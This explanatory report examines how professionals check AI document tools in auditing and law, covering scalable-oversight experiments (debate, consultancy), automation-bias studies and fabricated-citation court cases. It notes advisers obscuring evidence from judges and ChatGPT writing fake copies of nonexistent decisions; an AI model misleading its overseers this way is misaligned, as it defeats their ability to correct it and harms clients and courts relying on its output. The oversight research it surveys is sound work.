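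Deciding whether there is enough evidence more clearly requires a specialist. Software can calculate how many contracts an auditor should test for a given margin of error, but someone has to choose that margin based on how much harm a wrong opinion would do. The auditor must also know what other evidence she could get, because limited evidence may be acceptable when nothing better exists, but not when a phone call would settle the question.

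It is harder to say whether setting search criteria needs a specialist. The lawyers in the STAIRS study failed partly because they could not think of every name for an accident, and a language model can suggest dozens of synonyms in seconds. One of the lawyers whom Han and colleagues interviewed asks AI for keywords before every search. But a general model would be unlikely to suggest "Roman circle method", a name that the client's own engineers had given to a device. Fifteen of the 18 lawyers also said that they had to understand the client's aims and the applicable law before they could begin checking facts, so a specialist still has to decide the purpose of the search.

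### The side letter

In an invented example, a manufacturer delivers goods to a distributor on 10 December for £1 million, and its financial year ends on 31 December. The auditor asks a document tool whether the distributor can return the goods. The tool searches the contracts folder and answers that the sale is final, correctly quoting the word "non-refundable" from the sales contract. But the sales team's correspondence folder contains a side letter, signed the same day, that lets the distributor return the goods for a full refund within 90 days.

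| Check | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source exists | The contract is in the folder. | Pass |
| Quotation matches | The price clause contains the word "non-refundable". | Pass |
| Source supports the claim | The contract gives no right to return the goods. | Pass |
| Source is current and applies | Both parties signed it, it covers this delivery, and the folder contains no amendment. | Wrongly passes |
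| Documents agree | The checker has seen only one document. | Wrongly passes |

The letter could remove the whole sale from this year's accounts. Under IFRS 15, the international accounting standard on revenue, a company that grants a right of return recognises revenue only for the goods it expects the customer to keep, and only if it is highly confident that it won't have to reverse a significant part of that revenue later. If its records support an estimate that the customer will return 30% of the goods, it can recognise £700,000 in December. If it has never sold on these terms and can't make a reliable estimate, it may have to wait until the 90 days end in March, in the next financial year.

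Nothing in the contract would prompt a reader to look for the letter. An auditor who knows revenue recognition asks for it because a right of return affects how much revenue the company can report, even if the right appears outside the main contract. She also knows that sales staff under pressure to meet a year-end target sometimes offer such terms separately, so she would ask the sales director about side letters and ask the distributor to confirm the terms. An assistant without this knowledge would see a signed contract and an accurate quotation, and would have no reason to look further.

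The assistant could still ask the question if it were on her checklist, but someone who knew revenue recognition would have had to put it there. Once she had the letter, she or the tool could easily see that it conflicted with the contract. The specialist would then have to decide whether the person who signed it had the authority to bind the company, and whether one side letter was a reason to search the December sales for others. That search would need new criteria.

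### Knowledge of the field, the client and the tool

The auditor in this example relies on her knowledge of the field, but someone who knew the client well might find the letter too. If the company's sales had jumped every December and a batch of goods had come back every March, an auditor who had worked there for three years would suspect a right of return even though the contract ruled one out. She might also know that the sales team keeps its letters in a separate folder.

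Someone who knows how the tool usually fails would check which folders it had searched before relying on its answer. She would know that models often treat a passage as support for a claim when the two only share a topic, and that asking whether anything is missing works less well than checking against a list. She might not know why a side letter mattered, but she could warn the auditor that the tool had never opened the correspondence folder.

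One person seldom has all three kinds of knowledge. A revenue specialist may be new to the client, and a junior who has worked on the same audit for years may know its filing system better than the partner. Field knowledge is also narrower than a job title suggests. Twelve of the lawyers Han and colleagues interviewed said that unfamiliar technical or regional rules slowed their checks and made them more likely to overlook something. Choi and Xie found that senior accountants were more likely to step in when the software was uncertain, but seniority can bring all three kinds of knowledge, so the finding doesn't show which kind made the difference.

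A firm can divide this knowledge among a team if its members talk to one another. How the tool fails is probably the quickest part to teach, because the failures are largely the same for every client, but those lessons may go out of date whenever the supplier changes the model. Knowledge of a client takes longer to acquire, and the firm can lose it when one person leaves.

### Non-experts with AI help

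AI might also supply some of the knowledge that a non-specialist lacks. AI safety researchers study this possibility as part of scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In one design, a model writes a critique that points out possible flaws in an answer. In another, called consultancy, a human judge questions a single AI adviser before deciding. The adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned, which is wrong half the time. In a third, called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

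Results before 2025 were mixed. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invented problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early debate experiments. In 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on a reading test. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, debates without this advantage did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

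*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges in the 2023 experiment went wrong in consultancy because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. This matters for document tools because a judge who hears from only one adviser may have no way to discover what it has left out.

Three more recent studies tested people without specialist knowledge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and let them question an early version of GPT-3.5. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known developments in science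 and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser and as both debaters.

| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Questioning a model that was right 75% of the time | 55% | 71% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
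| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In the first experiment, people would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave. The half who had read arguments for both answers before questioning the model were more accurate when it was wrong, but showed no clear advantage overall. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. A non-specialist's check can therefore be less reliable than it looks when it depends on an unaided search for confirmation.

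Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people without it. They concluded that the assisted participants had probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. If so, the experiment is weak evidence that a model's help can replace expertise.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began with the right answer kept it in only 49.3% of sessions when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. They kept it more often with debate, but Rahman and colleagues had given the debaters relevant reference sources. An audit tool may not have equivalent sources.

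Carro and colleagues found a larger gain from debate, but their debate group started about 10 percentage points below the group with a single adviser. The difference of about nine points in final accuracy is a better guide to the benefit than the 16-point gain. An accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for a professional check. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised it to 65.3%. In the debate and group-discussion experiments together, judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the total. A firm could accept those judgements and send the rest to a specialist, but a quarter of those it accepted would be wrong.

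Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is no more promising. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without instructing them to hold particular beliefs. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but did not significantly improve the other judges' accuracy.

Jain and colleagues had more success with a simpler kind of help. They let an AI model rate the sentences it was confident about and gave people the 280 it was least sure of. Individuals working alone were right about these 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts, they did not do significantly better than people working alone, because they followed the model when it was wrong. A document tool could apply this by showing an assistant the relevant passages before it shows her any conclusion.

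When several people rated each uncertain sentence, the combined system was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI model alone. The quotations helped at first, but made no significant difference in the later round, when the workers had more practice. In that round, showing workers the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A firm may therefore need to change the help it gives beginners as they improve.

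None of these experiments required people to notice a missing document. The researchers had already chosen the question, and the judge had only to pick an answer or check a sentence. The results are therefore stronger evidence about checking whether a source supports a claim than about noticing missing documents. Debate could still help with missing documents in some cases. If one debater had to argue that the distributor could return the goods, and could search all the client's files, it would have a reason to look for the side letter, whereas a tool that had already found the word "non-refundable" might stop searching.

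That search would fail if both debaters could see only the contracts folder, or if the letter existed only in a salesman's private email. It would never begin if nobody thought to ask about returns. The debaters could argue at length about whether the distributor had received the goods before the year end without needing to mention the letter.

An AI-written checklist might help more. One lawyer told Han and colleagues that she asks AI for a checklist so that she doesn't miss a key step. Side letters are a well-known audit risk, so a good model would probably include them, and an assistant could then ask for them without knowing much about revenue recognition. The model would be less likely to include the returns that arrive at this client every March, unless someone had told it about them. Researchers could test this by removing one important document from each of a set of completed audit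 files and comparing how often specialists, unaided assistants and assistants with an AI-written checklist ask for the missing document.

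## Do specialists catch the errors?

Having a specialist check AI output helps only if the specialist finds the errors. Researchers have tested this mostly on doctors, and less often on auditors and law students. In many experiments, qualified people accepted wrong output on questions they could have answered correctly alone. In others, they rejected correct output, which can do as much damage.

### Why reviewers accept wrong output

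Research on automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, began in aviation. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced the problem to how people divide their attention. An auditor with several deadlines looks less closely at a tool that is usually right, which is sensible most of the time. But she can't tell in advance which outputs are wrong, so she looks less closely at those too.

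Fluent writing may also make errors harder for specialists to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language makes people more deferential, but none of the studies it found tested this directly. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues from legal practice that lawyers' usual proofreading skills are poorly suited to AI errors. One possible reason is that a tired junior who misreads a case often leaves other clues, such as a clumsy sentence or a missing date, whereas a language model may not.

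In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their answer to follow the advice in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. These harmful switches made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger when the experts had to hurry. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

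A reviewer may also know less about the material because she didn't gather it. NC State summarises an experiment in which Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby gave auditors a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Auditors who had inherited the analysis were less likely to act sceptically than those who had helped develop it. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of ownership. A document tool puts most reviewers in the same position as the auditors who inherited the analysis. It also deprives them of information they would have if they had searched the client's files themselves, such as which folders were not opened.

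### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a tool makes one error in every 50 items, and a reviewer who reads every item catches 60% of the errors. In 1,000 items, she finds 12 errors and misses 8. At five minutes an item, the review takes about 83 hours, or nearly seven hours for each error she finds. If the errors occur at random, she will find no errors in more than half of her batches of 50, which gives her little reason to stay alert.

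A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 1,000 items | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |

If the firm bought a tool that made half as many errors, and the reviewer relaxed until she caught only 20% of them, her clients would be no better off.

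She can also introduce errors. If she wrongly changes more than 12 of the 980 items the first tool got right (about 1.2%), the work will contain more errors after her review than before it. Reviewing a very accurate tool's work therefore improves it only if the reviewer leaves almost all of the correct items alone.

The firm would struggle to notice any of this. Its log would contain 12 corrections, but it would also contain 12 if the tool had made 60 errors and the reviewer had missed 48.

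Few experiments make errors as rare as they are at work, because researchers would need thousands of items to get enough errors to study. They usually plant errors much more often, which may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. On the other hand, participants know that no patient or client will suffer if they are careless.

### Recruiters and radiologists

An early experiment suggested that reviewers are less careful when the tool is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave professional recruiters algorithms of different quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the weaker one.

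Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgement as independent evidence, when both came partly from the same image.

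*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and the gains were in creating content. Most of the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, specialists will add less to accuracy as the tools improve, even if they remain the only people who can catch certain errors.

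### Doctors working with language models

Trials with language models have so far fitted that pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the earliest, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In the next, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on patient-care tasks, but they took longer and did not clearly beat the model alone. A trial published in 2026 found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination again had no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

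The results suggest that doctors caught some of the model's errors but also changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones. If they had caught the errors and left the correct answers alone, doctors using the model would have done better than the model alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* describes a dermatology experiment in which each doctor answered a question alone, saw the tool's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change her own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their response to the tool depended heavily on the citations.

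| Situation | Desired response | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, tool right | Adopt the tool's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors resisted wrong answers well when they saw no support for them, but when a passage appeared to support a wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Since no passage can truly have supported a wrong answer, they had probably accepted passages that were merely on the right topic. AI models made the same mistake when Verma asked them to check legal citations.

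The fall from 92% to 35% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the citations, so a difficult question may have made a doctor both readier to see support in a weak passage and less sure of her own answer. The result still weakens the common argument that citations make a tool safe because a professional can check them. These doctors checked each passage with the relevant sentences highlighted.

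Other safeguards have also fallen short. The dermatology paper cites a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate even though they had received AI training. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A trial with rarer errors was more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about one in 44, close to the rate in the worked example. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108, since they may have been wrong about some of those on their own. Still, the result suggests that specialists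 don't accept whatever a machine tells them.

### Law students

The main randomised evidence on legal work comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 127 upper-level law students to complete six assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it answers (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers randomised which assignments each student did under each condition.

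o1-preview and Vincent AI both improved the overall quality of students' work in four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025). The gains were 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, and came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview improved accuracy when students analysed a single document that the researchers gave them.

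The tools improved organisation more reliably than accuracy. This is awkward for supervising lawyers, who often treat clear organisation as a sign that a junior has understood the case.

LawNext also reports 11 hallucinations in the work students handed in using o1-preview and three in the work they handed in using Vincent AI. If every student finished every assignment, that is about one per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. These errors remained after whatever checking the students did. The totals don't include errors the students removed, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them. Both tools date from 2024, and current ones may hallucinate less.

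In a later trial with about 100 law students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. But University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* notes that students who began with stronger analyses sometimes produced worse work after incorporating the AI's revisions. This is a hint that bad revisions do more harm to a good lawyer's work, because they are more likely to replace something correct.

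### Auditors

Auditors can also err by trusting AI-supported advice too little. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on auditors who received such advice from specialists. Some experienced auditors seem to discount it because they dislike the idea that digital skills might outrank their own. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) reports that when auditors in the experiments discounted good advice, they became less sceptical of management and accepted more aggressive estimates. An auditor who distrusts the tool may therefore believe she is exercising professional scepticism when she is trusting the client more.

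Other auditors may be too impressed by their tools. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which the perceived sophistication of a data tool biased auditors' judgement. The bias disappeared when a supervisor had voiced concern that auditors were paying too little attention to signs of misstatement. A manager's attitude may therefore matter as much as the tool's quality.

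None of these experiments measured how many of a document tool's errors an auditor catches. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments that would come closer. They predict that automation will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgement on a later task, but their paper reports no results.

Checking whether published research can be reproduced resembles an audit in some ways, since the checker traces conclusions back to data. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams doing this work in quantitative social science. People using AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it.

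### How much experience helps

The clearest comparison of specialists by experience comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
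|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that measured only average performance with a good tool might conclude that it didn't need its most experienced staff. They were clearly more accurate than the others only when the tool was wrong, and even then they erred more than half the time. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, not just from being misled by a wrong one. An error rate of 30% is also far higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real product.

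Choi and Xie's finding that senior accountants were more likely to step in when the software was uncertain points the same way.

Experience should help most with errors that take understanding to spot. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers without specialist training checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted several kinds of error.

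| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

Beck and colleagues scored only whether a worker marked each figure as correct or incorrect, so random guessing would have caught about half of the errors in the last row. The workers had the rules on the screen but evidently didn't understand them well enough to apply them. Only 21% accepted another figure that was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity. The results support giving clerical checks to non-specialists and conceptual ones to specialists, but the researchers did not test specialists on the same figures, so the study can't show how much better they would have done.

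Some of the differences between reviewers had little to do with knowledge. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. On average, people spent as long on the wrong figures as on the right ones.

Qualified people can also miss errors that take no expertise to find. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw a list of which of the five answers were right, so they could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

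When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were still about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the low one, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. The AI label's effect was 22% in the researchers' statistical model, although the simple averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred to the AI most, and they might be the first people a school would ask to supervise such a system.

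Most of the gap appeared even when the number was labelled as a human's, so the teachers were anchoring on it regardless of who had supplied it. Some of what looks like automation bias is therefore an older weakness in reviewing anyone's finished work, which audit partners presumably share when they sign off a junior's file.

### Fabricated cases in court

Court cases provide evidence from real work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that their submission cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

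Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The legal journalist Joanna Goodman gives a total of 1,598 for 9 June 2026, including 1,115 in the United States and 59 in the United Kingdom. By 12 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal AI vendor. The total grew by about five a day in both periods, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

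Some of these cases involve people who represented themselves, not specialists, and Stanford CIS excluded them when it analysed who files such documents in American courts. Others involve large firms with many layers of review. Sullivan & Cromwell is one of America's oldest law firms and advises OpenAI on the responsible deployment of AI. The News' *Lawyering is thinking* reports that a partner at the firm apologised to a bankruptcy judge for fabricated citations and misquoted statutes.

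In the English case *Cork v Smith*, several checks failed in succession. Goodman reports that a junior associate at Pinsent Masons prepared an application with an AI tool that the firm was piloting. The tool displayed repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. The lawyers responsible for the case didn't know that the associate had used AI, so they had no particular reason to look for its typical errors. When the judge queried a citation, the associate replied with an AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate.

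In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted it. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside in 2025 after the wife appealed. The judge was reviewing a finished document that someone else had researched, much like an audit partner reviewing a tool's draft conclusion.

A fabricated case is one of the easiest errors to catch, so the court record is better evidence that professionals skip checks than that they check carefully and miss errors. The dermatology experiment is more worrying because the doctors looked at the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion.

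### Errors that leave no record

An expert in welfare law noticed several errors in a published report by Deloitte Australia, for which the firm refunded part of its fee to the Australian government in 2025. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* reports that the document cited studies and publications that did not exist, misquoted a judge and invented a reference to a court decision. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work. The government said that the main substance of the report was unchanged.

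The expert caught the errors, as a specialist reviewer should, but was an outsider who happened to read the report. Deloitte presumably had its own people review it first. The case shows that a firm full of specialists can miss such errors.

Nobody can calculate a catch rate from cases like these. A false citation leaves no court record if a lawyer deletes it before filing or if nobody ever notices it. Charlotin states, in a description carried by beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database does not track all fake citations. Its 2,184 cases are consistent with lawyers catching 99% of a very large number of errors or 10% of a much smaller number. The total may be rising partly because AI use has grown and judges now know what to look for.

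The record also over-represents errors that someone had a reason to find. In litigation, the other side's lawyers gain from exposing a false citation. Alex Smith of iManage, a company that makes document software for law firms, told Goodman that mistakes in contracts can go unnoticed until something goes wrong and the contract has to withstand scrutiny. David Howorth of Avvoka, another legal software company, considers invented cases an easier problem than real, plausible clauses that are wrong for the deal.

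No opposing lawyer checks an audit file either. The client's managers usually want the auditor to accept their figures, and shareholders never see the working papers. If an auditor wrongly accepted a tool's answer that a December sale was final, the error might not come to light until the customer returned the goods in March.

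## What do the rules require, and how much checking is enough?

An auditor who wrongly accepts a tool's answer about a December sale can't blame the tool. The regulators, courts and professional bodies that have addressed the question hold her responsible for the work, whatever software she used. They give much less guidance on how much of its output she has to check.

### Who answers for a tool's mistakes

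In July 2026, staff at India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), issued *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit*. The document calls responsibility for the audit opinion "non-delegable" and does not allow auditors to blame a tool for a wrong conclusion. A tool's output has to meet the same standard as any other audit evidence, so the auditor must understand its source, assess the risk of error or manipulation, and test it accordingly. The document isn't a binding standard, but NFRA's staff present each principle as a restatement of a duty that Indian auditors already have.

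The staff also say that an audit firm shouldn't rely on a vendor's claims about accuracy without its own evaluation, or let a gain in efficiency cut the time for review and challenge. Cutting that time is tempting, since the firm in the £11,000 example could save the most money by not checking at all.

British audit firms have a similar duty under a quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1. It requires each firm to run a system that gives reasonable assurance that its staff follow professional standards. The FRC guidance on AI explains how a firm might meet that duty. In its contract example, an auditor might wrongly believe that she has no responsibility for the contracts the tool didn't select, so the firm trains her to watch for signs that those contracts carry more risk than expected.

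The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries adopt or adapt. For AI tools, it chose to publish guidance instead of binding standards, Accounting Today reports. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the first guide appeared in November 2026 and explains what counts as an AI-enabled tool and how responsibility is divided between the firm and each audit team. The guide adds no new requirements. The guide on using and overseeing the tools during an audit is due in April or May 2027, according to IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*.

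In August, IAASB (2026) also proposed changes to three of its binding standards, including the one on audit evidence. The proposals include a new definition of audit evidence that takes account of digital information. Comments on IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026) were due by 15 December 2026, and auditors do not have to follow the new text until the board completes it and it takes effect.

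Lawyers are in much the same position. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules in New York, the American state with the most resident lawyers. In March 2026 the state's courts adopted a policy, Part 161, with effect from 1 June. It allows people to use AI in court filings and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who files a document must understand the AI tool's capabilities and limitations, "carefully review" the document and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. By signing the document, they certify that they reviewed it, and the court may penalise them if they did not. The same duties apply to people who represent themselves.

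The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, gives US lawyers an ethical baseline. It says the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results, and she may draw on other people's expertise.

Some public bodies apply the same principle to their own officials. Mondaq's *India’s Patent Office Sets Guardrails For AI-Assisted Examination* describes August 2026 guidelines that let patent examiners use AI to search for earlier inventions. Examiners must independently verify any invention or court case the AI suggests before relying on it. The guidelines include a checklist and a declaration on which officers record how they used AI.

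### Rules that say "verify" without saying how

A lawyer who accepts all of these duties may still not know how long to spend checking a particular document. Williams argues that the lawyer would need to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed on particular dates, but not how serious the failures were or how easily people detect them.

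Williams, who works for a New York appeal court, argues that legal institutions rely on procedures in place of this missing evidence. They require training, written policies and human review, and can document all three without knowing whether they work. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the law firm had already told its lawyers in writing to check AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations. The penalty included training courses on AI tools.

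That case supports only part of the argument. A lawyer who doesn't look up a citation has ignored a clear instruction, and knowing the tool's error rate would probably not have changed her behaviour. The criticism is stronger for omissions, because an instruction to review a document carefully doesn't include a method for finding a case missing from it.

Williams goes further and says that reviewing the output cannot reveal an omission even in principle, so the lawyer would have to redo the work. This overstates the problem. A specialist who knows the leading case will notice if it is missing without repeating the search, just as an experienced auditor asks for a side letter nobody has mentioned. But a lawyer new to the field won't, and neither will most people representing themselves. The New York model rule requires the same certification from all three groups.

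General rules are defensible. Williams reports that the New York City Bar Association keeps its guidance general because the tools change so quickly. A rule based on 2024 error rates would already be out of date. But lawyers settled on a working benchmark for the recall of older document-review software, so a profession can agree on a figure for a well-defined task.

Rules can also be specific without setting a number. New York's policy for its own judges and court staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing. One weakness of the policy is that when the court system's technology division approves a tool, it confirms only that the tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular task. A court clerk might reasonably assume that approval covers both.

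Accountants have made similar complaints about the FRC's guidance. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants based in England, collected views from its members and others in the field in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance in fact mentions it in several places, but always briefly. It recommends training staff in strategies for avoiding automation bias but doesn't describe any.

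Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI tools in auditing are features of products that firms already use. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, pointed out that small firms don't have the specialist teams the FRC assumes. Those firms would struggle if they also had to evaluate vendors' claims themselves, as NFRA's staff expect firms in India to do. Williams finds the same problem in legal aid, where the official advice is that organisations with few resources should track their own error rates.

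The FRC, NFRA's staff and the American Bar Association all tell professionals to check in proportion to the risk, but none of them specifies how much. NFRA's staff do separate testing a tool from relying on a particular output. How thoroughly a firm tests a tool before use should depend on the risk it poses to audits in general, while how well an auditor must understand and document an output should depend on how much her opinion relies on it. An output from a low-risk translation tool could therefore need close attention if her opinion turned out to rely heavily on the translated letter.

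### Europe's exemption for preparatory work

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by intended use and imposes heavier duties on those it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes helping a court research and interpret facts and law, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and filtering job applications. It does not include statutory audits or a private law firm's work for its clients, so most of the document tools that auditors and lawyers use fall outside these duties.

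Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The four qualifying tasks are preparing for an assessment that the list covers, carrying out a narrow procedural task, improving the result of completed human work, and detecting departures from earlier decisions. To qualify, a system that detects departures must not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

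The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and linking files as examples of preparatory work. A tool that searches case files for a judge might therefore count as preparatory, although it helps her research the facts. The provider makes this assessment itself, but must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and show them to the authorities on request.

The provider of an exempt system does not have to manage risks, keep logs, meet accuracy standards or design the system so that people can oversee it. The oversight duty specifically covers automation bias. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Providers therefore have little practical experience of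 judging which systems are exempt.

The case for the exemption is that most file handling is harmless, and heavy duties would discourage overstretched courts and agencies from using software that could help them. NFRA's staff similarly say that in audits, a translation aid doesn't need the same validation as an agent that selects and tests samples. If a tool only puts a complete file in date order, and the judge then reads the file, regulating the tool as though it decided the case would waste money.

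The argument against a lighter rule for preparatory work is that such work can still determine the final decision. The "walk away" search was preparatory, yet it left out the only clause the client could use. Three true sentences about a company's board minutes could lead an auditor to miss a serious threat to the company's survival. A lighter rule is safe only when the person making the decision can readily see what the tool left out.

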